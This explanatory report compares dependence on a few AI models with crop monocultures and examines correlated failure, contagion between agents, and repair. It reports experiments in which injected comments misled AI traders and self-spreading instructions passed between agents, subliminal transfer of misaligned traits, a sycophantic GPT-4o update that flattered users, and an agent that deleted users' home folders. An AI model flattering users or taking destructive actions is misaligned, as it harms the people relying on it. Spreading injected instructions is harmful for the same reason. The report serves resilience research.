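Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) estimates what companies spend on access to models through APIs, which let one program call another. Menlo invests in Anthropic, the company it ranks first. Its report is based on a September 2026 survey of nearly 400 American decision-makers, according to 岳's *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (2026). Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) uses actual payments by American businesses that use the finance company Ramp. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) asked financial firms which suppliers' models they use.

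| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of companies' API spending, September 2026 (Menlo Ventures) | 55% | 31% | 9% |
| Share of Ramp's businesses paying the supplier, October 2026 (Kharazian) | 44.8% | 40.6% | no figure |
| Share of financial firms using the supplier, 2026 (Cambridge Judge Business School) | 35% | 76% | 57% |

The sources differ on which company leads, but all show that a few companies supply most of the market. *Leaders, Gainers and Unexpected Winners in the Enterprise AI Arms Race*, an earlier survey by another venture capital firm, a16z, put OpenAI's share of spending at about 56%. On Menlo's figures, the top three companies had 95% of API spending in 2026, up from 88% a year earlier.

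Many firms already buy from more than one supplier. Only 56.8% of Ramp's business customers paid for any AI in October, so at least half of those that did must have paid both Anthropic and OpenAI. They may use the two companies' models for different work, so they don't necessarily have a backup.

Spending is also a poor measure of how much work each model does, because prices differ so much. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) counts the tokens that pass through its platform, which gives developers access to models from dozens of companies. Models with openly published weights processed 78% of those tokens in late November 2026, up from 31% a year earlier, but closed models still accounted for nearly three-quarters of spending. Agents accounted for 79% of the tokens that month.

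In early December, OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* showed one version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash processing 77.8 trillion tokens a week. Another version of the same model came second, with 13 trillion. This concentration is the nearest equivalent to a vast area planted with one clone, but the data cover only one platform and leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. The platform's users are also probably more willing than most to switch to something cheaper. Use of the leading version had fallen by 28% in a week, whereas farmers could not switch clones until the next planting season.

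These figures don't show any single model with a share close to the 80 to 90% of American maize that had Texas cytoplasm. Anthropic's 55% covers several models, as do its competitors' shares. But a model's share of a particular job can be much higher than its overall share. If most banks screened payments with one model, their use would barely change the total number of tokens, but a weakness in that model could let the same fraud through at all of those banks.

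Firms may not know enough about the AI products they buy to tell whether a backup uses the same base model as the product it would replace. For *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the Bank of England and the financial regulator surveyed British firms. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026) reports that, of the roughly 100 firms that completed the survey, only 24% said they understood their outside suppliers' AI systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances about safety. More than half of the systems that the firms considered most important came from outside suppliers.

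## Can a failure pass between AI agents like a disease?

Errors, false claims and odd enthusiasms have passed from one AI agent to another in experiments, mostly in groups of six to thirty agents. But agents that share a model can also fail together when nothing passes between them, because the same input or event reaches them all. This common exposure is probably the bigger danger for identical agents at present, since it doesn't require contact between them.

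### Failing together without any spread

The frost that ruined Ireland's potatoes in 1739–40 hit every field directly, but the blight of 1845 spread from plant to plant. Reid and colleagues make the same distinction for AI agents. They list errors that cascade through a network separately from "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs.

If 10,000 shopping agents running the same model read a web page that misleads the model 30% of the time, about 3,000 of them will fail almost at once. The reproduction number is still zero, because no agent passed the failure to another. Someone who saw only the number of failures might mistake this for a fast-spreading epidemic and block messages between the agents, which wouldn't help. The remedy is to take down the page or change how the agents read it.

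In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which AI traders bought and sold a single share without messaging each other. When the traders had accurate information about the share's true value, adding more of them brought the price closer to it, so their similarity did no harm. The researchers then gave every trader the same eight comments each round, all claiming that the stated value was 25 to 30% too high and telling traders to use a lower one. With only AI traders in the market, the average gap between the price and the true value rose to five to seven times its baseline. Ordinary bad news might mislead the traders less, since it would not include instructions.

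In a separate test of seven models, more capable models behaved more alike once the researchers removed the part of their trading that corrected the price. Models from the same company were not clearly more alike than others, but the test compared only 21 pairs and could easily have missed a difference.

### A model of AI-managed wealth

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) uses a simulation to examine when AI investment advisers would make a market fall worse. Each client has an agent that forms a view of the market, chooses shares, checks the risk and trades. The agents follow fixed rules and are not language models, but Kohli uses measurements of real models to set how closely their views agree. Each agent depends on one of a few suppliers, and the largest supplier has an 80.5% market share, equal to one company's share of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026. Share prices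 are based on the real returns of 20 large American companies between 1990 and 2022, and the agents' trades then move them.

The risk checks matter most. Half of the agents reduce their holdings when prices become more volatile, and three in ten halve their holdings once the client has lost more than 15%. The agents run these checks every day and trade immediately. Clients also consult their agents more often after large market moves.

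Kohli calculates how many independent investors would have as much diversity of opinion as a very large number of these agents:

effective number = 1 / {(1 − h) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)H]}

Here h is the share of the variation in views that comes from clients' individual circumstances, and ρ is the share of the remaining variation that is common to all suppliers' models. H measures market concentration as the sum of the squares of the suppliers' market shares, so it equals 1 when one supplier has the whole market. With Kohli's figures (h = 0.4, ρ = 0.48 and H = 0.66), the answer is about 2.0. Even an unlimited number of equal-sized suppliers would raise it only to 3.5.

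In Kohli's model, so little diversity does not cause mass selling. In the worst 1% of cases, the agents' trades make the market fall over five days by 0.6% when they manage 1% of it, 1.4% when they manage 5%, and 2.2% when they manage 15%. Replacing the actual mix of suppliers with ten equal ones makes almost no difference. Combining varied settings for the risk rules, sales spread over five days and a cap on the agents' share of trading reduces the fall by 63%.

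An agent's opinions mostly lead it to sell one share and buy another, which has little effect on the market as a whole, whereas the risk rules make many agents sell all kinds of shares at the same time. Varying the suppliers in Kohli's market does not prevent this synchronised selling, because it comes from the rules. Similarly, the nuclear genes of American maize varied in 1970, but the susceptibility was in the cytoplasm.

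Some of this selling spreads between agents, because one agent's sales lower prices and raise volatility, which can trigger another agent's rules. In a simplified version of the model, an initial fall in prices grows by a factor of 1/(1 − κ), where κ is the further fall that each unit of fall causes. The same formula gives the total size of an outbreak with a reproduction number of κ, as long as κ is below 1. A κ of 0.5 would double the fall, and a κ of 0.95 would multiply it by 20. But the estimated κ reached only 0.06, which would add about 6% to the fall, even in a harsher version in which every agent had the risk rules. Most of the synchronised selling therefore seems to come from agents reacting separately to the same rise in volatility.

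Concentration on one model matters much more when a single supplier goes wrong. Kohli gave some of the agents falsely pessimistic information for five days and measured how far the market fell.

| Who receives the false information | Share of agents affected | Fall in the market |
|---|---|---|
| Every supplier | 100% | 1.2–1.3% |
| The largest supplier to consumers | 80% | 1.05% |
| The largest supplier to businesses | 40% | 0.67% |
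| One of ten equal suppliers | 10% | 0.19% |

With ten equal suppliers, an error by one does less than a fifth of the damage that an error by the dominant supplier would. But any of the ten could make such an error, so having more suppliers reduces the damage from each error rather than the number of errors. Using many suppliers gives no protection against false information that reaches them all.

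Kohli also concludes that shared opinions crowd clients into the same stocks and that a greater variety of models would help. The simulations only weakly support the second claim. Switching to ten equal suppliers reduced crowding by about 1% in the main version, which was within the margin of error, and by about 5% in a version where agents acted more strongly on their opinions. Giving more weight to clients' individual circumstances reduced crowding by 10% in the main version and 15% in the other.

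When Kohli replayed the crash of 2020 with agents managing a tenth of the market, the fall deepened from about 40% to 48%. In a replay of the 2008 crash, the final fall was slightly smaller than without the agents, because the agents sold early and bought back before the bottom. These figures depend on many assumptions. For example, the model has no traders who wait to buy when the agents sell, and such traders could soften a crash.

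Other research disagrees about how much similarity matters. *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets* (Qiu and Han, 2026) finds, in a market model, that when AI traders represent information more similarly, their positions synchronise and extreme losses become more likely. But the European Central Bank finds that language models deciding whether to withdraw money from a fund can arrive at different beliefs, so such agents do not always act the same way.

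### Experiments in which errors spread

The simplest test of contagion is to give one agent a wrong answer and count how many others accept it. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) did this in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, using six copies of grok-4.3 and 36 invented problems. When each agent could send messages to two others, the first error caused an average of 0.67 new ones. The average rose to 1.33 with four recipients and 1.67 with five. In each case, a third of the agents that received the error accepted it.

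In *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Jamshidi (2026) tested six agents running on different models. The agents answered 1,317 questions and read each other's answers over five rounds. False claims had a reproduction number of 1.08. Checking claims against outside sources, giving less weight to unreliable agents and isolating the worst ones reduced it to 0.81. If each round counts as one generation, 100 false claims would grow to about 147 in five rounds at 1.08 and shrink to about 35 at 0.81. The highest reproduction number, 1.21, came from networks in which a few agents had most of the links.

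Agents can pass on ideas as well as wrong answers. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) had six agents work on a shared programming project and gave one of them a passion for whale welfare and an urge to share it. In one trial, agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 soon began writing code to translate whale calls. Some harmful instructions also spread, though less readily than harmless ideas, and several models rejected them completely.

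The same researchers tested longer chains, in which two agents talked briefly and the infected one then carried only its saved files into a conversation with a new agent. Some ideas survived ten of these steps. Others kept spreading but lost their original content because each agent reworded them.

Much larger groups can converge on an arbitrary choice. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) describes a study by Giordano De Marzo and colleagues in which each agent saw all the others' choices and then chose again. Llama 3 70B agents could reach agreement only in groups of up to about 30, and GPT-4o agents in groups of up to about 80. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents still reached agreement in a group of 1,000, the largest tested. There was no correct answer and nothing at stake, so the study shows that agents tend to follow the majority, but not whether they would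 follow it into an obvious mistake.

There is less evidence on mixing models. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that models differ widely in susceptibility. In the chains, Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted all the self-spreading messages they tried, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Agents on a resistant model should slow an idea's spread, as resistant plants slow a fungus. But the six agents in Jamshidi's experiment already ran on different models, and false claims still had a reproduction number above 1. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested mixed teams on programming, hiring and peer review, and found that models from different families had the same blind spots. As with crops, a mixture helps only if some of its members resist the particular thing that is spreading.

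There is little sign of such epidemics outside the laboratory. Papadopoulos and colleagues searched the records of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found several attempts to start one, none very successful. In their own version of the site, they could not get an idea to spread through posts alone. The agents trusted posts less than direct messages, and unrelated posts weakened the effect of those carrying the idea.

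### Where the epidemic equation works and where it misleads

If an agent passes on an error with probability p at each contact, the reproduction number is p times the number of other agents it contacts, so the error spreads when the agent contacts more than 1/p others. The results from Niu and colleagues fit this well, because new errors rose in proportion to the number of links. They also point out that the result would change if agents divided a fixed amount of communication among more recipients. Each link would then carry less influence, and adding links would not raise the reproduction number.

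But a reproduction number of 1.67 did not lead to runaway growth. When Niu and colleagues let the errors run their course on 12 of the problems, only about a third of the other agents ended up wrong, even though every agent in the group of six was linked to every other and the first error had already reached them all.

The average can also be misleading when the agents are identical. Suppose a false claim convinces every copy of a model on a third of the problems and no copy on the rest. The average acceptance rate is one third, so with five links per agent the average reproduction number is 1.67, but the actual number is 5 on a third of the problems and 0 on the rest. The averages from Niu and colleagues cannot show how close their agents came to this pattern, but copies with the same weaknesses are likely to come closer to it than a varied population would.

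The equation also assumes that one contact can be enough to pass on a failure. Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) found in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* that small language models usually needed several contacts. They told an agent how many of its ten peers accepted a claim about the next day's temperature in Boston, then measured the probability that it would accept it too. For a plausible claim, this probability reached 50% when three expert peers or more than nine unreliable ones accepted it. A mistaken belief might therefore not spread from a single agent, even if a cluster of agents could spread it to the whole group.

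In networks of 30 agents, a claim reached 67% of the agents on average when each agent's contacts were also in contact with each other, compared with 43% when the links were mostly random. A disease that needs only one contact to spread would normally do less well in the clustered network, because more of the contacts would be with agents that are already infected. Once the whole group had accepted the claim, the agents continued to accept it after the researchers removed the permanent believers that had introduced it. Reducing contact enough to stop a new error from spreading might therefore have no effect on an error that a group already accepts.

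*Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) finds that predictions of a group's behaviour generally become less accurate as the number of links per agent varies more. In *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026), a single persuader shifted many agents' beliefs, partly because others passed its message on beyond its own contacts.

### Subliminal learning and host range

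Some traits can pass from one model to another through training data that seems unrelated to those traits. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) had a model that preferred owls write sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. Data that looked harmless could also pass on misaligned behaviour. *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, in April 2026.

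Cloud and colleagues found that this happened only when the teacher and student shared a base model. A preference for owls slightly changes the teacher's internal calculations and therefore which numbers it writes. A student with the same starting weights can learn to write similar numbers by making the same internal change, which also gives it the preference. In a model with different weights, the same numbers need not be connected to owls.

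This resembles a pathogen's host range, the set of plants it can infect. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested transfer between two model families, OLMo and Qwen, and found that preferences for cats, dogs and tigers did not transfer. After training on numbers from an OLMo model that favored cats, a Qwen model named cats 1.2% of the time, compared with 2.0% before.

Even between copies, the effect depends on the training method and the opening instructions. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found it in openly available models when they fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, but not when they trained all the weights. In one case, the student named wolves as its favourite animal about 50% of the time when given the same instructions as in training, but 13% of the time with none. OpenAI does not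 publish how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders cannot tell whether the original results with its models have the same limits.

When a trait passes from a teacher model to a student model, related traits may pass too. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested preferences for cities, animals and colours, and found that preferences similar to the teacher's often grew more in the student than the teacher's own preference did. A developer who checks the student only for the teacher's known trait could therefore miss the larger change.

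The comparison with host range has limits. The subliminal learning that Cloud and colleagues studied takes place during training, so it would spread from one generation of models to the next rather than among running agents. The restriction to one base model applies only to hidden signals. A message in plain language can influence any model that can read it. The experiments with DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Opus also suggest that ordinary training on another model's answers can pass weaknesses between model families.

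### Blind evolution and deliberate search

A fungus's mutations arise whether or not they would help it get past a plant's defences, so a resistance gene such as Yr15 can stay effective for decades before a mutation overcomes it.

A person can deliberately search for an attack that works on an AI model, and can have another AI system do much of the searching. If the model's weights are public, the attacker can download an exact copy, test attacks on it in private, and use one that works against every agent running that model. Open-weight models handle most of the tokens on OpenRouter, so this kind of testing could affect a great many agents. With a closed model, the attacker has to test through the supplier's service, where someone may notice. In either case, the attacker probably won't know an agent's private instructions and tools, so an attack that works in testing may still fail against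 a deployed agent.

Attackers can also target a popular model, as they can popular software. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that adding more trading agents on the same model does not spread the risk of a deliberate attack, because it gives attackers more to gain. It also argues that records of past incidents will tend to understate the most damaging attacks.

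Papadopoulos and colleagues produced messages such as the one about whales by having a language model rewrite candidates to improve them, then keeping those that spread best. They usually repeated this for nine generations, which would take the maize fungus about three months. But they failed to find even a harmless message that would spread through Claude Sonnet 4.6.

AI developers can also search for inputs that would make a model fail, and they can do so before anyone has used those inputs, although no search can cover them all. Hooker could not test his maize this way in 1963 because he had no race T.

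### Speed, distance and weather

The 1970 blight took about six months to spread from Florida to Canada. A message between agents arrives in seconds, wherever they are, so an error could pass through many agents before anyone noticed, as the Slammer worm did through computers. Agents are separated by the number of steps a message must take between them. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that a new idea seldom reached the rest of the team when the agent that had it could message only one teammate, which then had to pass it on.

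An agent's instructions and workload affect how easily it catches and spreads ideas, somewhat as weather affects the spread of a plant disease. In the same study, agents with no task or settled role picked up ideas more easily than busy ones, which often got distracted and forgot to pass them on. A short warning about self-spreading ideas in an agent's instructions made it almost immune. Banerjee and Moghaddas likewise found that one model accepted claims from a single peer when they described the model as credulous, but never when they described it as hardened.

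Unlike farmers, who cannot change the weather, companies can change their agents' instructions, though many will probably keep the defaults. The agents in the chain experiments started with the standard instructions of OpenClaw, a popular program for running agents, and Papadopoulos and colleagues expect most autonomous agents to have similar ones. If so, agents on different models may still be operating in much the same conditions.

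## Is a population of AI agents easier to repair than a crop?

In about a day, an AI company can replace a faulty model everywhere it runs that model, whereas American farmers had to wait until 1972 for enough resistant maize seed. This is the strongest difference people claim between AI agents and crops, and it is real, but distributing a fix is only one of five stages of repair. Somebody first has to notice the failure, find its cause and make the fix, and afterwards undo the damage. The earlier stages have taken AI companies days or weeks, and they cannot undo some of the damage.

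### The withdrawal of a flattering model

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions among the effects.

OpenAI watched the response for two days and by Sunday knew that something was wrong. Late that night it reduced the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version. This took about 24 hours, partly because engineers wanted to avoid causing new faults. The episode lasted about five days.

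OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI did not say how many people used the faulty version. Some users would have chosen another model or not used ChatGPT on those days, but the number affected was probably very large.

OpenAI had tested the update with standard sets of questions, conversations with experienced staff, safety checks, and an A/B test, which compared the new version with the old one on a small number of users. The model did well on the questions, and the trial users liked the new version. Some of the staff thought it "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI followed the users' preference and released the update.

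The users' approval was a poor guide because the fault itself could win approval. OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes, each of which had looked useful, combined to weaken the training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. One of them rewarded the model for thumbs-up ratings, and people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one. A test of whether users like a model will therefore tend to pass a model that flatters them, whereas blight causes visible symptoms in maize.

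| Stage | American maize | Gros Michel banana | GPT-4o update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Scattered signs from 1968, general alarm in August 1970 | From 1890 in Central America | 2–3 days |
| Finding the cause | September 1969 to April 1970 | Managers spent years treating the wrong cause | First explanation about a week after release |
| Making a fix | Companies still had the ordinary inbred lines | United Fruit found resistant varieties in the 1920s | OpenAI still had the previous version |
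| Distributing it | Two winters of seed production | United Fruit switched in 1962 | About 24 hours |
| Undoing the damage | Fields recovered, but the lost grain did not | The soil stayed infected for decades | Users had already received the advice |

OpenAI had a working replacement ready, as the seed companies did in 1970. It could also use the replacement before it understood the fault, because the trouble had started with a recent update that it could reverse. A weakness that has been in a model from the start is harder to deal with, since the previous version may have it too.

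### Three faults in a programming agent

A year later, Anthropic took longer to repair Claude Code, its programming agent. Users complained for weeks that the agent had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes made in 2026.

| Change | Purpose | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | Shorter waits | 4 March | 7 April | 34 |
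| Clearing old reasoning from idle sessions | Faster, cheaper restarts | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
| An instruction to write less | Shorter answers | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

These changes altered the software and instructions around the models, not their weights, and customers who used the same models through Anthropic's API were unaffected. Agents can therefore be exposed to the same fault through a shared product as well as a shared model.

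The second change contained a bug. The software was supposed to clear the agent's old reasoning once, when a user came back after more than an hour, but it kept clearing reasoning at every later turn. The agent therefore continued working while losing its record of why it had made earlier choices. The bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm it, partly because two unrelated experiments stopped them from reproducing it.

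Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but at first could not tell them from the normal variation in feedback. The three changes affected different users at different times, so the decline looked patchy. The company had similar difficulties in 2025, which it attributed to infrastructure bugs in *A postmortem of three recent issues*, where it also conceded that detection had taken too long.

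Uniformity can make a failure harder to notice. In 1970, farmers in Indiana could compare their own dying maize with Terry Williams's healthy field. If every copy of a model makes the same mistake, there is no copy without it to compare against, and a firm that has one copy check another's work may be reassured when they agree. While investigating the bug, Anthropic had two of its models review the code containing it. Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not. This was a single test, but it suggests that a different model can be more useful as a reviewer than extra copies of the same one.

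### Fixes that carry new faults

Two of the three Claude Code changes were repairs. One responded to complaints that the agent sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. The other was an instruction to write less, added because Opus 4.7 was wordier than its predecessor. Anthropic tested this instruction for several weeks and saw no harm, but on one test in a broader set run later, it lowered the scores of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3%.

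A fix sent to every copy replaces one uniform population with another, so any fault in the fix reaches every copy too. Banana exporters made this kind of replacement slowly when they switched from the Gros Michel to the Cavendish. The CrowdStrike update of 2024 put the same fault on millions of computers in a day.

Anthropic promised to release risky changes more gradually. If a company gives a change to 5% of its users first and notices a fault within three days, the other 95% never encounter it, and the company has an unaffected group for comparison. But rare faults take longer to show up in a small group, because collecting the same number of cases takes twenty times as long at 5% of the usual traffic. If the change fixes a security hole, most users also stay vulnerable in the meantime. OpenAI's A/B test was also a small release, but it did not help because the company was measuring the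 wrong thing.

Catching the fault before anyone uses the model is better still. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because it "didn't quite meet the bar". In April 2025, OpenAI had released an update despite its own testers' doubts.

### A fault that came back

Some faults return because they survive in the material developers use to make the next model. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. The company noticed the increase but did not think it was serious.

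The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found the source. ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of its responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", nearly 80 times the rate in other responses. The training for this personality had rewarded playful language. In 76.2% of the data sets that OpenAI checked, the reward tended to be higher for answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" than for answers to the same problem without them. The habit then spread to the model's other responses. Developers also reuse a model's answers as training data, so each round of training could strengthen the habit.

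OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, and the goblin references came back. The maize companies had the same timing problem, since the seed for the 1970 crop was already in storage when Hooker's group isolated race T.

OpenAI added an instruction to its programming tool telling GPT-5.5 to avoid mentioning the creatures. It also published a command that removes the instruction, for users who like goblins. Such an instruction suppresses a tendency but leaves it in the weights. If the tendency were dangerous, the fix would last only as long as the instruction stayed in place and the model obeyed it.

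### Weights that nobody can recall

OpenAI could withdraw its GPT-4o update because the model ran on computers it controlled. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot get the downloaded copies back. Discussing the GPT-4o episode, the podcaster Paul Roetzer said that with an open model "you can't roll these things back", according to Marketing AI Institute.

Hybrid maize seed is easier to withdraw than a weight file. Growers buy new seed each year, so once companies stopped selling seed with Texas cytoplasm, most of it soon disappeared from American fields. A weight file does not deteriorate, and anyone who has one can keep copying it without going back to the developer, just as a banana grower can keep producing the same clone from suckers without going back to the company that first sold it.

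The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but each user has to install it, and many will be as slow as the computer owners who ignored Microsoft's patches. Some will have fine-tuned the old version and will need to repeat that work. The delay may be shorter where many customers use an open model through one hosting company, which can change the file for all of them. Open-weight models process most of the tokens on OpenRouter, so much of their use may be easier to repair than one would guess from the number of downloads. Users who want the weakness, perhaps because it makes the model easier to misuse, can keep the old version.

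Open weights also protect a firm that holds its own copy, because it gets a bad update only if it installs one, and it keeps a working model if the supplier closes or cuts it off. If GPT-4o's weights had been open, nobody could have recalled the flattering version, but far fewer people would have received it in two days.

### Damage that outlasts the repair

Restoring a model does not reverse what it has already done. In July, Willison (2026) quoted OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files. Sottiaux said the agent would try to redirect the user's home folder setting to a temporary folder, then delete the real home folder by mistake. He knew of only a handful of cases, mostly where users had given the agent full access without the usual protections. A better model would not recover the files, although a backup might.

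Agents can also do a lot of damage in a short time. Suppose that 10,000 agents each make 200 decisions a day and a fault makes 1% of those decisions wrong. A five-day repair would be very fast by the standards of farming, but the agents would have made 100,000 bad decisions by then. If the decisions are drafts for a person to read, most of the errors only waste that person's time. Payments, deletions and messages to customers are harder to take back.

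### What can do the work in the meantime?

A slow repair matters less if a substitute is available. Belgians who lost most of their potatoes in 1845 still had bread, whereas Irish labourers depended on potatoes for nearly all their food. A firm whose model has failed might be able to use an older model, a rival's model or human staff instead.

Restoring an older version is usually the quickest fix, and it was enough in April 2025. But it helps little if the older version has the same weakness, and that version may no longer be available. Executives surveyed for the IBM Institute for Business Value's *The calculus of AI sovereignty* listed model withdrawals among the unexpected changes that had affected them in the previous two years.

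The Pentagon has provided a large test of switching to a rival AI supplier. Anthropic wanted its contract to bar the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon refused. In March 2026 the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk and allowed six months to remove its products. Claude had until recently been the only large language model publicly known to run on classified military networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*

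Installing a different model on those networks takes minutes, but the rest of the switch took about seven months, longer than a maize crop takes to grow. Each replacement needed security approval, which one contractor told Air Force Times could take 12 to 18 months. Palantir also had to rebuild parts of Maven, the military intelligence and targeting system it supplies, which had prompts and workflows built with Claude Code. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Emil Michael, the official in charge, as saying that about 90% of the classified work had moved by 10 September. In early October, Prensa Libre carried a BBC report, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), that the department had stopped using the company's tools.

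Some of the delay was not technical. Staff who preferred Claude stalled in the hope of a settlement, and military approval is slow, so most firms could probably switch faster. But the department could keep using Claude during the move because the model had not failed. It could not have done so if Claude had become dangerous overnight. Michael called it a mistake to have been "solely reliant on one model", regardless of who was right in the dispute.

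People also have to learn a new model's faults. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told Scientific American she worried that staff would trust the replacement too much at first. Users who have learned where Claude goes wrong may keep checking for its mistakes while the new model makes different ones. Similarly, banana dealers who knew how to ripen only the Gros Michel had to relearn their trade.

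A rival's model may also be unavailable just when many firms need it. The AI Downside's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Went Down at the Same Time* (2026) describes overlapping outages on 3 September 2026, for which none of the companies gave a clear cause. The site exists to criticise AI, but it notes that some Claude models kept working, and that users leaving one failed service may have overloaded the next. Spare capacity is limited. In April, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that computing power was "a constraint across the entire industry". Similarly, resistant maize existed in 1971, but there was not enough of it.

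Rival products can share a cloud provider or even a base model. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) describes a study by Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen that warns of both. The study drew on 50 interviews and did not measure how often failures from these shared dependencies happen.

Human staff are the substitute least likely to fail for the same reason as the model. At the Pentagon, some people went back to searching large data sets by hand with Microsoft Excel. They were slower, but they still knew how to do the job. A firm that has dismissed the staff who screened its payments cannot count on them, and hiring and training others could take longer than repairing the model.

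### How ready are organisations to switch?

The available surveys come from companies that sell related products, so their figures need some caution. IBM, which sells tools for managing AI from several suppliers, worked with Oxford Economics to survey 1,000 executives, 71% of whom thought it would be difficult to change their main AI supplier or model immediately. Among those who had switched or tried to in the past two years, 75% had found it difficult, citing the work of moving data, retesting models and meeting legal requirements. Most firms had at least two suppliers, mainly because different departments and countries had bought different products. Reducing risk ranked last among the reasons. Having several suppliers for these reasons does not mean that one supplier's model can take over another's work.

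Zapier, which sells automation software, found that 89% of business leaders believed they could change supplier within a month, though those who had tried were less positive. The two surveys are compatible, because a switch can be possible within a month and still be difficult. A month is too slow for many failures. In IBM's survey, 81% of executives thought that a seven-day outage at their main supplier would have severe or critical effects.

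Written plans don't show that agents are easy to repair either. ITPro's *UK firms accelerate ‘sovereign AI’ plans* reports that Red Hat, another software company, found that 67% of British firms were preparing for the loss of a main AI supplier, but 43% of those still expected moderate to significant harm if it restricted service. Campus Technology's *Survey* (2026) describes a survey by the backup company Keepit, in which 94% of IT decision-makers were confident that their recovery plans covered AI agents, but only 32% tested the plans monthly. Monthly testing is demanding, and some of the others may test quarterly. But confidence is weak evidence when few firms have had to replace an agent quickly. A firm could learn more by switching off its main model for an afternoon and seeing which work stops.

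## When is diversity worth its cost?

Diversity is worth its cost when losing everything at once would be much worse than losing a little at a time, and when the alternatives fail for different reasons. But a farmer or firm that chooses a less common option bears the whole cost, while most of the benefit goes to other people. After the 1970 epidemic, American plant breeders relied more on having replacement varieties ready than on getting farmers to plant many varieties. Researchers who study AI disagree about how harmful shared algorithms are, and their conclusions depend heavily on the kind of decision they examine.

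### Why growers keep choosing the same variety

Suppose a country has 10,000 equal farms and one wheat variety yields 3% more than the others. A farmer who plants something else gives up the full 3% but makes the country's crop only about one ten-thousandth less uniform. Nearly all the benefit of that small reduction in risk goes to other people. So farmers who each reason correctly can end up with more risk than they would have agreed to as a group.

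Farmers have some incentive to plant a different variety from their neighbors. If the popular variety fails, grain becomes scarce, and a farmer with a healthy crop can sell it at a high price. But that farmer has to accept a lower yield every year while waiting for a disaster that may never come, and the unusual variety may fail too.

*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) models a similar conflict among writers who use AI. In its model, when one writer moves closer to the AI's style, every other writer who values being distinctive is worse off, including those who don't use that style at all.

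Warnings often fail to change what farmers plant. The National Research Council's *Genetic Vulnerability and Crop Diversity* (1993) gives the example of Sonalika, an Indian wheat variety. Officials stopped recommending it because it was susceptible to leaf rust, but farmers kept planting vast areas of it because they could harvest it early and liked the colour of the grain.

Besides farmers and processors, the agencies that certify seed also want uniform crops, according to William Brown's *Genetic Diversity and Genetic Vulnerability*. In parts of Europe, approval rules effectively kept non-uniform varieties off the market. Brown was chairman of the seed company Pioneer, so he had reason to point to pressures outside the breeding industry, but these pressures were real.

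### The 1972 study and its aftermath

A 1972 National Academy of Sciences study found that American farmers relied on few crop varieties. Hybrids bred from six inbred lines covered 71% of the maize area. Two varieties made up 96% of the pea crop, and one made up 69% of the sweet potato crop.

The often-quoted maize figure counts inbred lines. It does not measure how much of the crop shared Texas cytoplasm, which made the crop susceptible in 1970. Sixty lines with that cytoplasm would have been just as susceptible as six.

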